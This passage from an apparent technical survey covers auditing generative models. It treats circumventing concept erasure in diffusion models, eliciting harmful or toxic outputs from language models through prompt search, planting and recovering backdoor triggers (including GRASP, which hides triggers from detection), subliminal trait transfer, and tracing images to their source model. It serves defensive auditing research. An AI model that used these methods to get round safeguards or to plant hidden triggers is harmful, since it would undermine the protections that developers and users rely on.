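To check whether inversion might be too powerful to test for erased concepts, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut one church picture into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. Inversion had reconstructed the intact picture at 26.3 decibels from a seed with a score of 23,050, but it reconstructed the shuffled one at 15 decibels from a seed with a score of 23,890.

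A further calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how unusual these scores are. The score is half the seed's squared length plus 8,192 · ln 2π. The squared length of an ordinary seed averages 16,384, so its score averages about 23,248. The standard deviation is √8,192, or about 90.5. This gives

shuffled church: (23,890 − 23,248) / 90.5 ≈ 7.1
intact church: (23,050 − 23,248) / 90.5 ≈ −2.2

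Inversion doesn't give every picture a typical seed. About one ordinary seed in 70 scores as low as the seed for the intact church, but fewer than one in 100 billion score as high as the seed for the shuffled church.

But this test used a single, extreme picture. Shuffling puts a sharp edge around every patch, and fine detail is hard to reconstruct whatever a model was trained on. A photograph of an unfamiliar subject has ordinary edges and textures, so the model could reconstruct it much better. The result also depended on the settings. With ten rounds of refinement per inversion step instead of five, the reconstruction of the intact church reached only 16.9 decibels, almost as bad as that of the shuffled one.

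### Comparison with the original model

Rusanovsky and colleagues also ran their test on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, the original model's average PSNR was within 0.4 decibels of every erased model's. Its relative distance was 2.17 for parachutes and 2.06 for churches, close to the highest values for the erased models. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that erasure removed little. But the results would look the same if the test couldn't detect removal at all, and the study included no model known to have lost a concept.

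The relative distance can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The published distances behind it appear to be squared. For parachutes after ESD, the table puts the concept seeds 386,000 from noise, the reference seeds 159,100 from noise, and the two sets 49,500 from each other. As plain distances these are impossible, because the direct route would be longer than the detour. Their square roots are 621, 399 and 222, which fit together exactly. Dividing the square roots by 90.5 expresses them in standard deviations of ordinary noise, as in the last two columns here:

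| Model and concept | PSNR | Relative distance | Concept seeds' distance from noise | Reference seeds' distance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, parachutes | 32.5 dB | 2.17 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| ESD, parachutes | 32.5 dB | 2.43 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Original, nudity | 34.2 dB | 1.37 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| EraseDiff, nudity | 34.1 dB | 0.54 | 13.8 | 18.8 |

ESD got the study's best erasure score for parachutes, even though its parachute seeds were slightly closer to ordinary noise than the original model's. The score is a ratio, and it rose because the seeds of the ordinary photographs had moved even closer to noise.

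Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, found that a model trained with EraseDiff to remove nudity could barely draw everyday scenes, with an FID of 233 against 17 for the original model. Yet inversion reconstructed nude pictures about as accurately as it did with the original model. All the seeds had become very unusual, but those of the ordinary photographs had moved furthest, so the relative distance fell below 1.

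These figures also weaken the shuffled-church check. In the erased models, the seeds of intact churches were typically 6.5 to 8.3 standard deviations from noise, and the shuffled church's seed, at 7.1, fell within that range. Inexact inversion probably explains much of this distance, since Staniszewski and colleagues found that even a model's own pictures can give unusual seeds. An auditor should therefore report both distances, not just their ratio.

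### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues then looked for several distant seeds for the same picture. They started with the code of an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the decoder produced the target picture. They inverted the adjusted code to get a seed, then repeated the procedure with other photographs. For each concept, they used five target pictures and at least ten starting photographs per target.

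The seeds were far apart, with average cosine distances between 0.61 and 0.81. Two independent draws would almost always be between 0.97 and 1.03 apart, so the recovered seeds were still more alike than random ones. Accuracy was lower than with one seed per picture. For Van Gogh, churches and garbage trucks, the average PSNR fell below 25 decibels in every model. The relative distance for Van Gogh reached 6.57 after ESD, compared with 4.89 in the original model, so the maximum of 2.49 applies only to the single-seed test.

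They suggest that having so many seeds makes a concept harder to erase. But the variety of seeds probably comes from the decoder, which turns many different codes into nearly the same picture. Inversion maps each code to its own seed, because separate paths don't merge. Erasure doesn't change the decoder, so a picture would have many seeds even if the image network had lost the concept. The seeds were about as far apart in the original model as in the erased models.

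### An untrained network passes a simple test

Some audits invert with an empty prompt to avoid the erased word. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that this reproduced the concept more than 92% of the time for every erasure method it tested. ESD's formula helps explain why, since the training changes the model's prediction for the forbidden prompt and uses its prediction for the empty prompt only as a reference.

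In March 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, called a successful reconstruction of this kind "definitive proof" that visual knowledge of the concept persists. In August, the same group published a control that contradicts this. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the search to an image network with random weights, which can't know anything about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift. Classifiers then checked 50 reconstructions of each:

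| Search on the untrained network | Recognized as Van Gogh | Recognized as Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| More accurate inversion (TINA) | 60% | 88% |
| TINA+, with a limit on shrinking | 0% | 0% |

Making the inversion more accurate produced more false positives. An untrained network could pass, for example, if it always predicted zero noise. Each inversion step would then only shrink the code, and each generation step would enlarge it again, so the "seed" would be a faint copy of the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that the codes did shrink in the untrained network, when they should have grown towards the length of ordinary noise.

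Their remedy compares the squared length of the code at each step with the value expected from adding real noise,

a_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − a_t) · 16,384

and penalizes the search if the length falls more than ten standard deviations short. This is a loose limit. At the last step it allows seeds as short as 121 without any penalty, while ordinary ones are between 126 and 130. It also ignores everything about the seed except its length.

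The relative distance would not detect this failure. If every picture's seed shrank almost to nothing, the concept seeds and the reference seeds would be equally far from noise. The ratio for the untrained network would then be about 1, the same as for a network that had forgotten nothing.

With the limit in place, TINA+ still recovered nudity from 92% of pictures on average across eight erasure methods, Van Gogh's style from 67%, and four kinds of object from 75% to 90%. The limited search therefore needs a trained network, but this doesn't settle whether the network must have been trained on the concept.

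### A model that never saw the concept

The best control would be a model trained the same way on the same data, minus every picture of the concept. None of the audits discussed here has trained a large text-to-image model like this. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) treats the output of such a retrained model as the ground truth for erasure, but explains that training one would cost too much.

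Suppose an erased model reconstructs churches at 28.7 decibels. If a control model trained without churches also reached 28.7 from equally likely seeds, the result would not show whether the erased model had kept the concept. If the control reached only 24, or needed much less likely seeds, the erased model would have retained something the control never learned. The difference would be specific to churches, because the control would still have seen castles and town halls.

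Accuracy alone probably wouldn't separate the two, since the dog model tested by Zhu and colleagues reproduced churches almost as accurately as dogs. But that model took no prompt and didn't use compressed codes, so Stable Diffusion may behave differently.

An auditor could approximate the missing control in easier ways. The auditor could invert pictures of things that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as a new building or car. If these pictures score as well as pictures of the erased concept on every measure, the test can't show that the model retained the concept. The auditor could also train the model on an invented concept, much as auditors plant images for a model to memorize, then erase the concept and compare the result with a copy saved before that training.

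The choice of target images also needs care. Xiang and colleagues used pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated before the erasure. Each picture already had an ordinary seed in the original model, so it may be easier to recover than a new photograph of the same subject.

### Searching for a word instead of a seed

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) search for a new word rather than a seed. They use textual inversion on the erased model to learn one word vector from a small set of example pictures (30 for objects). Then they put the new word into a prompt and generate 500 pictures from fresh seeds. The vector has 768 numbers, or about 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and must work with any seed, so it can hold little detail about particular pictures. The fresh seeds contain no information about the example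 pictures.

Seven erasure methods were tested by comparing pictures made with a concept's ordinary name to pictures made with a word learned by inversion. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased object in 9.9% of pictures made with its ordinary name and 57.9% of those made with the learned word. The original model, before erasure, scored 77.9% with the ordinary name. For two film stars, the average recognition rate rose from 8% with the ordinary name to about 66% with the learned word, compared with 91% in the original model.

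Two of the seven methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, change how the software generates pictures but not the model's weights. The concept is certainly still in those models, so they show how well the search works when nothing has been removed. The search reached 76% and 80% on them, as high as on the original model. It reached 40% to 60% on the five methods that do change the weights, so those methods either removed something or made it harder to find.

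Textual inversion can teach a model new objects, so using it to recover an erased concept doesn't prove that the concept was still there. Pham and colleagues ran a small control experiment to address this. They trained two diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros, and tried to learn a word for zero in each. They also tried to learn words in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters, two that were common in a large collection of web images and two that were rare or absent.

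In both experiments, the results were worse when the subject was missing or rare. This supports the method, but the results are only pictures, without scores, so an auditor can't tell how close to 57.9% a model that had never seen the objects would have come. The digit zero may also be an easy case, because a model trained on sixes, eights and nines has already learned to draw closed loops.

### When the search for a word fails

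The seed test gave nearly the same result for every erasure method, but the search for a word separates them clearly. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, in which a model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, in which it can no longer draw the concept. They applied several tests to seven methods and 13 concepts. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept:

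| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

All seven methods seem to work when tested with ordinary prompts. But the learned word brings the concept back in most pictures after UCE, and in almost none after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept's images. Lu and colleagues consider gradient ascent close to true removal.

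The low scores may have another cause. As the last column shows, the three methods that best resisted the learned word also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. If a model draws everything badly, a search may fail even though the model still holds some knowledge of the concept. Pham and colleagues likewise found that their few failures were in models that could produce poor pictures even for unrelated prompts. To check for this, an auditor could run the same search for a concept that nobody erased. If that search fails too, the first failure is weak evidence of erasure.

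Seed searches and word searches differ most in their results on STEREO, an erasure method that its developers designed to withstand prompt searches. When Xiang and colleagues compared the two on STEREO models, the learned word recovered the tench in 2% of cases and the seed search in 66%. For nudity, the rates were 17% and 97%. They conclude that STEREO stops text from producing the concept but leaves the visual knowledge in place. However, their seed search fits 16,384 numbers to each target picture, while a learned word has to produce the concept from fresh seeds, so the seed search might do better even if the knowledge were gone. Settling this would require testing a model that was never trained on the concept.

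Lu and colleagues also gave the erased model part of a picture to work from. When they hid part of an image and had the model fill it in, the classifier recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every erasure method. But they ran the classifier on the whole image, including the part they had supplied. In another test, the original model carried out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. The concept appeared in 42.7% of pictures for UCE and 1.1% for gradient ascent, though here too some of the content came from outside the erased model.

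The "extra noise" column is better evidence that a concept survived, because the procedure uses no picture of the concept. The software adds noise after each denoising step, repeats the generation several times and keeps the picture that best matches the concept's name. Picking the best of several raises the score somewhat but adds only a few bits of information. With ESD-x, the concept appeared in 30.7% of the selected pictures, compared with 3.6% in ordinary use. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that erased concepts often return when a user keeps the same prompt and changes only the seed. This involves no search that could supply the concept, so the concept must come from the model.

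### Relearning from a few pictures

Polowczyk and colleagues measure how easily an erased model relearns a concept. They invert a few pictures of it, blend the resulting codes to make more examples, and use these to train a small set of additional weights. Their Knowledge Recovery Score is the share of the lost performance that returns:

(score after relearning − score after erasure) / (original score − score after erasure)

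For parachutes, it was 81% after ESD, 4% after AdvUnlearn and 0% after Scissorhands. They take quick recovery as a sign of "short-term" forgetting, in which the knowledge is still there but hard to reach, and slow recovery as a sign of "long-term" forgetting, in which something else has replaced it.

AdvUnlearn is a problem for this interpretation because it is described as retraining the text encoder. If it leaves the image network alone, that network still contains everything it learned about parachutes, even if the recovery score is low. Relearning may be slow only because the altered text encoder interferes. Scissorhands has the same problem as gradient ascent, since its nudity-erased model had an FID of 129 on everyday scenes.

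Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning on a few pictures can teach a model something new. An auditor would need to know how quickly a model that never saw parachutes learns to draw them, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

Polowczyk and colleagues tested whether retraining a model also brings back things that the new pictures didn't show. They took a model whose concept of nudity had been erased with ESD, retrained it using only pictures of nude women, and then asked it for nude men. In 100 pictures, a detector found male genitals 22 times, compared with once before the retraining and 24 times in the original model. The new pictures could not have supplied that anatomy, so the model had probably retained it through the erasure. When the erasure was done with UCE instead, the count rose from 3 to 10.

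## Finding hidden behaviours and triggers in language models

An auditor who tests for an erased concept knows what to look for and has pictures of it. With a language model, the auditor may know only that a certain kind of output would be bad, such as abuse in reply to a harmless question, and has to find out whether any input leads to it. Finding such an input shows that the model can produce the behaviour. To show that somebody trained the behaviour in, the auditor also needs to compare the result with the same search on comparable models that were not trained to do it. To find the cause, the auditor needs the search to return the phrase or instruction that was used in training.

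### Searching for a prompt and an output together

In 2023, Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for auditors who can describe a bad output but can't spell it out. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for a prompt x and an output o. For example, the score might be high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The search then tries to

maximize φ(x, o) + λ · ln p(o | x)

The second term favours outputs that the model would produce after that prompt, and λ sets its weight. The software changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output, until greedy decoding from x produces o and the score is high enough.

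Ordinary gradient-guided token search works badly on the output. The gradient at an output token reflects how the token affects later tokens, but not how likely the model was to write it. No tokens follow the last one, so the gradient of ln p(o | x) there is zero. ARCA computes this probability exactly, since one pass through the network gives the probability of every possible token at that position. It uses gradients only to estimate the effect on later tokens, averaging them over several randomly chosen tokens.

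This made a large difference when Jones and colleagues searched GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, for harmless prompts with toxic completions. ARCA reliably found some, while AutoPrompt, an earlier search without the exact term, never did. They had to score toxicity word by word, because when they used a neural classifier, the search returned non-toxic text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic.

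They also searched for prompts that would make the models name each of the 100 US senators then in office. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, or 55% when prompts could contain only lowercase tokens. Some prompts revealed errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and identified Rick Scott as governor of Florida, an office he had already left.

Failed searches were much less informative. When the prompt and the comment could share no tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded on toxic comments three tokens long. Some of these comments may have no prompt that produces them under this rule. But ARCA succeeded only 58% of the time even on comments that at least one search had produced from GPT-2. Jones and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of certifying that a model lacks a bad behaviour.

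The prompts also don't show why a model behaves as it does. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that had drawn toxic comments from GPT-2 and gave them to GPT-3, which produced toxic text in response to 20 of them. The toxicity may come from the kind of text both models learned from, or from loaded words in the prompts, rather than from anything peculiar to GPT-2. Testing similar prompts that the search had not selected would have shown how much toxicity to expect anyway.

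### Training a model to propose prompts

ARCA has to start again for every target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use amortized search instead, training a model called the investigator to propose a prompt for any given string. The training has three stages:

1. The researchers run existing prompts through the target model, record its responses, and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. In one experiment they used a million such pairs. At this point the proposed prompts are on the right topic but often fail to produce the exact string.
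2. The investigator proposes several prompts for each string. The researchers compare them by the probability that the target model gives the string, and train the investigator to prefer the better ones. This technique is called direct preference optimization (DPO).
3. DPO tends to settle on a single trick, usually an instruction to repeat the string. The researchers therefore train further investigators with the reward ln p(y | x) − λ · ln q(x | y), where q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would propose prompt x for string y. Familiar tricks now score badly.

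The last stage follows the Frank–Wolfe optimization method. It produced investigators that used other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics or a table of facts that leads naturally into the string.

To test the stages, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue 4,096 excerpts from web pages, then had the investigators generate prompts intended to make each continuation at least as likely as the original excerpt did. The score was the log-probability of the continuation under the best of several prompts, averaged over all continuations. It was −0.84 after the first stage, −0.62 after DPO and −0.53 for the combined investigators. An instruction to repeat the continuation counts as a full success, so a high score doesn't mean the investigator has identified where the continuation came from.

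The same applies to their most striking result. They took 574 harmful sentences and allowed 25 attempts to get a model to write each one. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 98.8% of them word for word. The same attacks worked for 75.8% of the sentences on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but for only 9% to 12% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama models' safeguards evidently did not stop them from writing most of these sentences. But nothing suggests that the models had stored the sentences, since a prompt can supply most of a sentence.

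Investigators can also look for a kind of behaviour instead of an exact string. In one test, the behaviour was giving a particular wrong answer to a question that people often get wrong. One investigator wrote a qualifying response, and another looked for a prompt that would produce it. The full method succeeded for 85.2% of the wrong answers within 25 attempts, but an investigator with only the first stage of training reached 81.7%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model under test, also judged success, so its own misconceptions could have affected the scores.

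### Planted triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. An attacker who controls some of the training data can teach the model to respond in a chosen way whenever a secret trigger appears, and to behave normally otherwise. Trigger inversion is an attempt to recover the trigger from the behaviour. For an image classifier, this might mean searching for a small patch that makes the model classify pictures of one class as another. For a language model, it means searching for tokens that produce a suspicious output.

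The main difficulty is that many inputs produce the same output. Suppose only one in 10^30 of the roughly 10^47 possible ten-token prompts makes the model write the attacker's text. That leaves 10^17 working prompts, of which the attacker may have planted ten. A search that minimizes −ln p(target | prompt) can stop at any of the 10^17.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 measured how serious this problem is. Its organizers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model, to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Teams received the model's weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to guess the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the version with 1.4 billion weights. One score measured how well the guessed triggers produced the target. The other, recall, measured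 how many runs of words each planted trigger shared with the guess most similar to it. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Guesses | Producing the target | Matching the planted triggers (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team could make the model write almost any of the targets. Random sentences scored about as well as the team's recall of 0.167 through accidental overlaps, so that score does not mean the team found one trigger in six. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes that auditing a finished model for backdoors has limits and that developers should prioritise controlling the training data. Maloyan also hypothesises that the gap between the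 two scores grows with model size.

A better optimizer might not have helped recover the planted triggers. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search at a planted trigger, small changes often gave a prompt that produced the target more reliably. The organizers tried to fix this before the final phase, after which improving on the planted triggers took longer but was often still possible. A search for the most effective prompt would therefore often have moved away from the true trigger, even if it had started there.

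The training did leave one visible trace. Searches for a trigger that produces a new target went much faster if they started from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing in common. One team discovered and exploited this during the final phase, but in practice an auditor would rarely have a known trigger to start from. Maloyan and colleagues point out that a real defender may also lack the list of targets and the model as it was before fine-tuning. Without the earlier model, it is hard to tell whether a backdoor makes a target easy to produce or whether any model would produce it easily.

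### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

The auditor may not need the exact trigger to tell that a model has a backdoor. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2020, tested this on a large scale. In each round, independent evaluators ran the teams' detectors on withheld collections of clean and backdoored models. The detectors only had to decide which models had backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and lists 17 such rounds, covering image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. The best team's AUC was at least 0.86 in 16 of them and 0.71 in the other, a cybersecurity round.

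Because the collections included clean models, these scores are evidence that the detectors responded to something the backdoor training introduced, but not that they found the triggers. PICCOLO, which led two of the rounds on text, represents an unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the words that dominate the mixture, without trying to recover the exact trigger. In tests on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it reached an AUC of around 0.9.

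Some of the methods that Reese and colleagues count as trigger inversion don't look for a trigger. For the game-playing agents, one team measured how strongly small changes in what an agent observes affect its decisions. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams had perfect scores. One looked for sequences that the model had memorized unusually well, and the other used a method called BAIT to look for the output the attacker wanted.

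BAIT relies on a side effect of backdoor training. The model sees the target text so often that if the auditor adds the target's first word to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, follows the most likely continuations, and averages their probabilities over many ordinary prompts. If some continuation stays very likely whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor.

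The April 2024 round had only 12 models, but BAIT also reached an AUC of 0.98 on a collection of 125 that included them. Five trigger searches, adapted to look for a trigger and a target together, averaged 0.61. BAIT therefore recovers the output the attacker planted, but not the trigger, and gives good evidence that somebody trained that output into the model. However, it needs a fixed text to find, and some planted behaviours don't have one. Reese and colleagues also describe versions of the language model Gemma 2 whose tone becomes condescending when a certain word appears.

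### When the search finds the real trigger

Searches on image classifiers sometimes recover the trigger an attacker planted. In one TrojAI experiment, some traffic-sign classifiers had learned to misread a sign when it carried a small coloured polygon. The evaluators optimized small patches to make each classifier misread signs, then examined the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. For kinds of sign that the attacker had planted a trigger for, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of them looked like it. The evaluators had restricted the search to patches of about the right size and position, which an auditor without inside knowledge might not be able to do.

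Even here, the effect of a patch did not always identify the cause. One patch had the same effect as a planted trigger, but the trigger was an Instagram-style photo filter. After the evaluators set aside the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the rest worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. Such weaknesses are real faults that nobody planted, and Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. A model might learn, for instance, to associate soccer fields with schools, and so classify a military base as a school because it has a soccer field.

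They also describe several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, it takes a lot of computation, and it struggles when several triggers lead to one output or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can make the search harder with a technique called GRASP, which trains the model so that its behaviour changes more steeply around the trigger, leaving gradient descent with little information to guide it. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

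In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that none of the earlier methods they review had been shown to find the true trigger in a language model. They tried to find triggers using ten copies of a small model, FLAN-T5, which they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in five of the copies, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made the model label almost any negative review as positive.

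A search for words that turn a review positive will first find words like "magnificent", which are no sign of a backdoor. To avoid them, the method looks for the phrase z with the lowest value of

M(z) + λ · K(z)

M(z) is the average margin by which the model scores the right label above the wrong one after z is added to a review, so it is negative when the phrase makes the wrong label score higher on average. K(z) measures how closely the network's internal representation of z resembles those of genuine positive reviews. The software first removes the most obviously positive and negative words. Then it ranks the remaining tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each with another token, and repeats until the phrases have three tokens.

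The token "seriously" was among the top five in all five backdoored copies. The paper shows the whole planted phrase ranking first in one copy, just ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in another, behind "Overall some treat". The search had therefore come very close to the cause, but an auditor who didn't know the answer could not have chosen among these candidates. The three-token limit also happened to suit the planted phrase.

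As a detector, the method completely separated the backdoored copies from the clean ones. But there were only five clean models, so if an auditor used them as controls in the ranking test described for memorized text, the p-value could not be lower than 1/6.

### Putting the effect of fine-tuning into words

A model can also acquire a hidden behaviour from data that look harmless. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists acquires the same trait. SALVE, the prompt search by Hu and colleagues described earlier, looks for the written instruction that makes the original model best predict the data. This instruction serves as a readable substitute for fine-tuning on the data.

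This search has a better chance of finding the true cause than trigger inversion does. Let s* be the instruction that the teacher received and s the one that the search is trying out. Averaged over the queries x, the loss is

L(s) = H + average of KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

H doesn't depend on s, and the divergence is zero only if s leads to exactly the same predictions as s*. In trigger inversion, a prompt only has to produce one string, and a huge number of prompts can do that. Here, the instruction has to account for the probabilities of all possible responses to every query, so with enough data the true instruction is the best solution. In practice, SALVE finds only an approximation, which usually names the trait in different words.

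However, the search uses the training data and the original model, not the fine-tuned student, so the recovered instruction describes what the data could teach, which a particular student may not have learned. Two Llama 3 models hardly changed their favourite animal after fine-tuning, yet SALVE reliably recovered the animal from the same data. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual way of fine-tuning made the trait hard to learn. The Llama models began to show the preference when the researchers added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's instructions during training and testing, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. An auditor therefore has to test the model as well as the data to find out what that model has learned.

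Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on real data. They started with 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which developers use to teach models what people like. For each pair, they measured how much an instruction to be sycophantic made a small model favour the preferred answer, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. They did the same with an instruction to be malicious. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction, but that models trained on them still acquire the trait.

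To judge the prompts that SALVE recovered, one language model used each prompt to generate five guesses about how the training might have changed behaviour, and another checked whether any guess was right. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost always scored near zero, so the trait must have come from the selected data and not from a bias in the search. The wording of the prompts was less reliable, and one included both an instruction only to compliment people and an unrelated warning about carbs.

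All of these datasets were built to carry a hidden trait, most of them from a single instruction. A real dataset may teach many things at once, and Hu and colleagues expect a single prompt to capture only the strongest. SALVE also requires the training data, which an outside auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't have.

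## Tracing an image to the model that made it

Origin attribution uses inversion to learn about an image instead of a model. An auditor might want to know whether a particular model generated a fake news photograph or a suspicious entry in an art competition. Some developers prepare for this by adding a watermark to every output or training the model to leave a detectable pattern. Inversion does not require either step, so it also works on pictures already in circulation.

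Tracing an image to its model relies on the limited range of a decoder. A decoder turns a small code into a much larger picture, so the pictures it can produce fill only a tiny part of the space of all pictures, much as a curve takes up none of the area of a plane. Its own pictures lie in that part, apart from rounding in the saved file. A photograph almost never does, so even the code that best reproduces it leaves some error. In Stable Diffusion, the diffusion network adds no comparable restriction, because every code can be produced from some seed, so an auditor can find out only whether the picture came from this decoder.

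### From whole generators to decoders

GANs have no separate decoder, so early attempts searched for the latent from which the generator would reproduce the image. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the 2020 paper that introduced the face generator StyleGAN2, found that this search reproduced the generator's own faces much more closely than it reproduced photographs, and proposed using the difference to identify generated pictures.

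*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general test called RONAN. The paper proves that if a model is deterministic and the search always finds the best input, every picture the model generated has a smaller error than every other picture, because only the model's own pictures have an error of zero. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is, and real searches don't always find the best input. Detailed pictures are harder for any model to reproduce, so RONAN divides each picture's error by its error in an unrelated reference model.

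To choose a threshold, the auditor generates N pictures with the model, inverts them, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their errors. A new picture counts as the model's own if its error is below

μ + σ · ((N − 1) / √N) · √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

where t is a critical value of Student's t distribution. With the usual settings and N = 100, this works out at about μ + 3.2σ. The rule is a standard test for outliers, and it limits how many of the model's own pictures the auditor misses. It doesn't limit how often the auditor wrongly attributes somebody else's picture to the model, which matters more in an accusation. Only tests on other pictures can measure that.

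Across eight generators, RONAN identified 95.7% of the models' own pictures with a false-positive rate of about 5%. In one experiment with three small generators, the comparison pictures were photographs from the models' training data, and their reconstruction errors were still visibly larger than those of the generated pictures. Training a generator on a photograph therefore does not put the photograph in its range, so origin attribution is different from membership inference.

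*How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (Wang, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that RONAN was about 50% accurate on Stable Diffusion, no better than guessing when half the pictures come from the model. RONAN recognized most of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, but it also wrongly attributed 485 of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 to version 1.4.

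Their own method, LatentTracer, uses the decoder inversion described earlier, starting from the encoder's code and refining it with 100 steps of gradient descent. This avoids having to recover the seed, which is difficult because the auditor rarely knows the sampler, prompt or number of steps. LatentTracer attributes the image to the model if the remaining error is below a threshold set by the same rule as RONAN's.

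The encoder and gradient descent separated generated pictures from others well only when used together. With the encoder alone, the errors of the two groups overlapped. Gradient descent from a random code started about 100 times as far from the true code, took 400 steps, and also left an overlap. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, combining the two methods cut the search from 88 seconds per picture to 22.

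LatentTracer distinguished a model's own pictures from those of other models with an average accuracy of 93.4%, and from photographs with an average accuracy of 97.9%. Its false positive rate varied widely between pairs of models. It wrongly accepted none of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 when inspecting Stable Diffusion 2, but 81 of 500 pictures from SDXL (16%) when inspecting Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also missed about 4% of the inspected models' own pictures. If the errors had followed a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of μ + 3.2σ would have missed only about one in 1,500, so some generated pictures must have had unusually large errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that complicated shapes cause some of these misses and that very bright pictures cause some of the false positives.

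### Comparing two reconstructions

Better autoencoders weaken this kind of test. An autoencoder that loses little detail can reproduce almost any photograph, so its own pictures no longer stand out. In *AEDR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that LatentTracer's accuracy fell to between 48% and 57% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In one comparison, LatentTracer attributed all 500 pictures from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer models' larger codes probably help them reproduce pictures they didn't make.

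AEDR sends the picture through the autoencoder twice and compares the two losses. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and R(x) = D(E(x)) the result of encoding and decoding x, the two losses are

L₁ = the mean squared difference between R(x) and x
L₂ = the mean squared difference between R(R(x)) and R(x)

and the score is L₁ / L₂. A photograph loses more on the first pass, which removes whatever the decoder can't produce. The second pass starts with a picture that the decoder has already made, so it loses less. A picture that the model generated has already been through the decoder before the test begins, so it should lose about the same amount on each pass and have a ratio near 1.

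Suppose a generated street scene has losses of 0.0010 and 0.0010, while a photograph of fog has losses of 0.0004 and 0.0001. A test that used only the first loss would attribute the fog to the model before the street scene, because the fog's loss is smaller. Dividing the first loss by the second gives 1 for the street scene and 4 for the fog, so a test that looks for a low ratio correctly puts the street scene first.

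The ratio removes much of the effect of image complexity, but not all of it, because plain photographs also tend to have similar losses on both passes. AEDR therefore multiplies the ratio by a measure of how uniform the picture is:

H = Σ P(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|)

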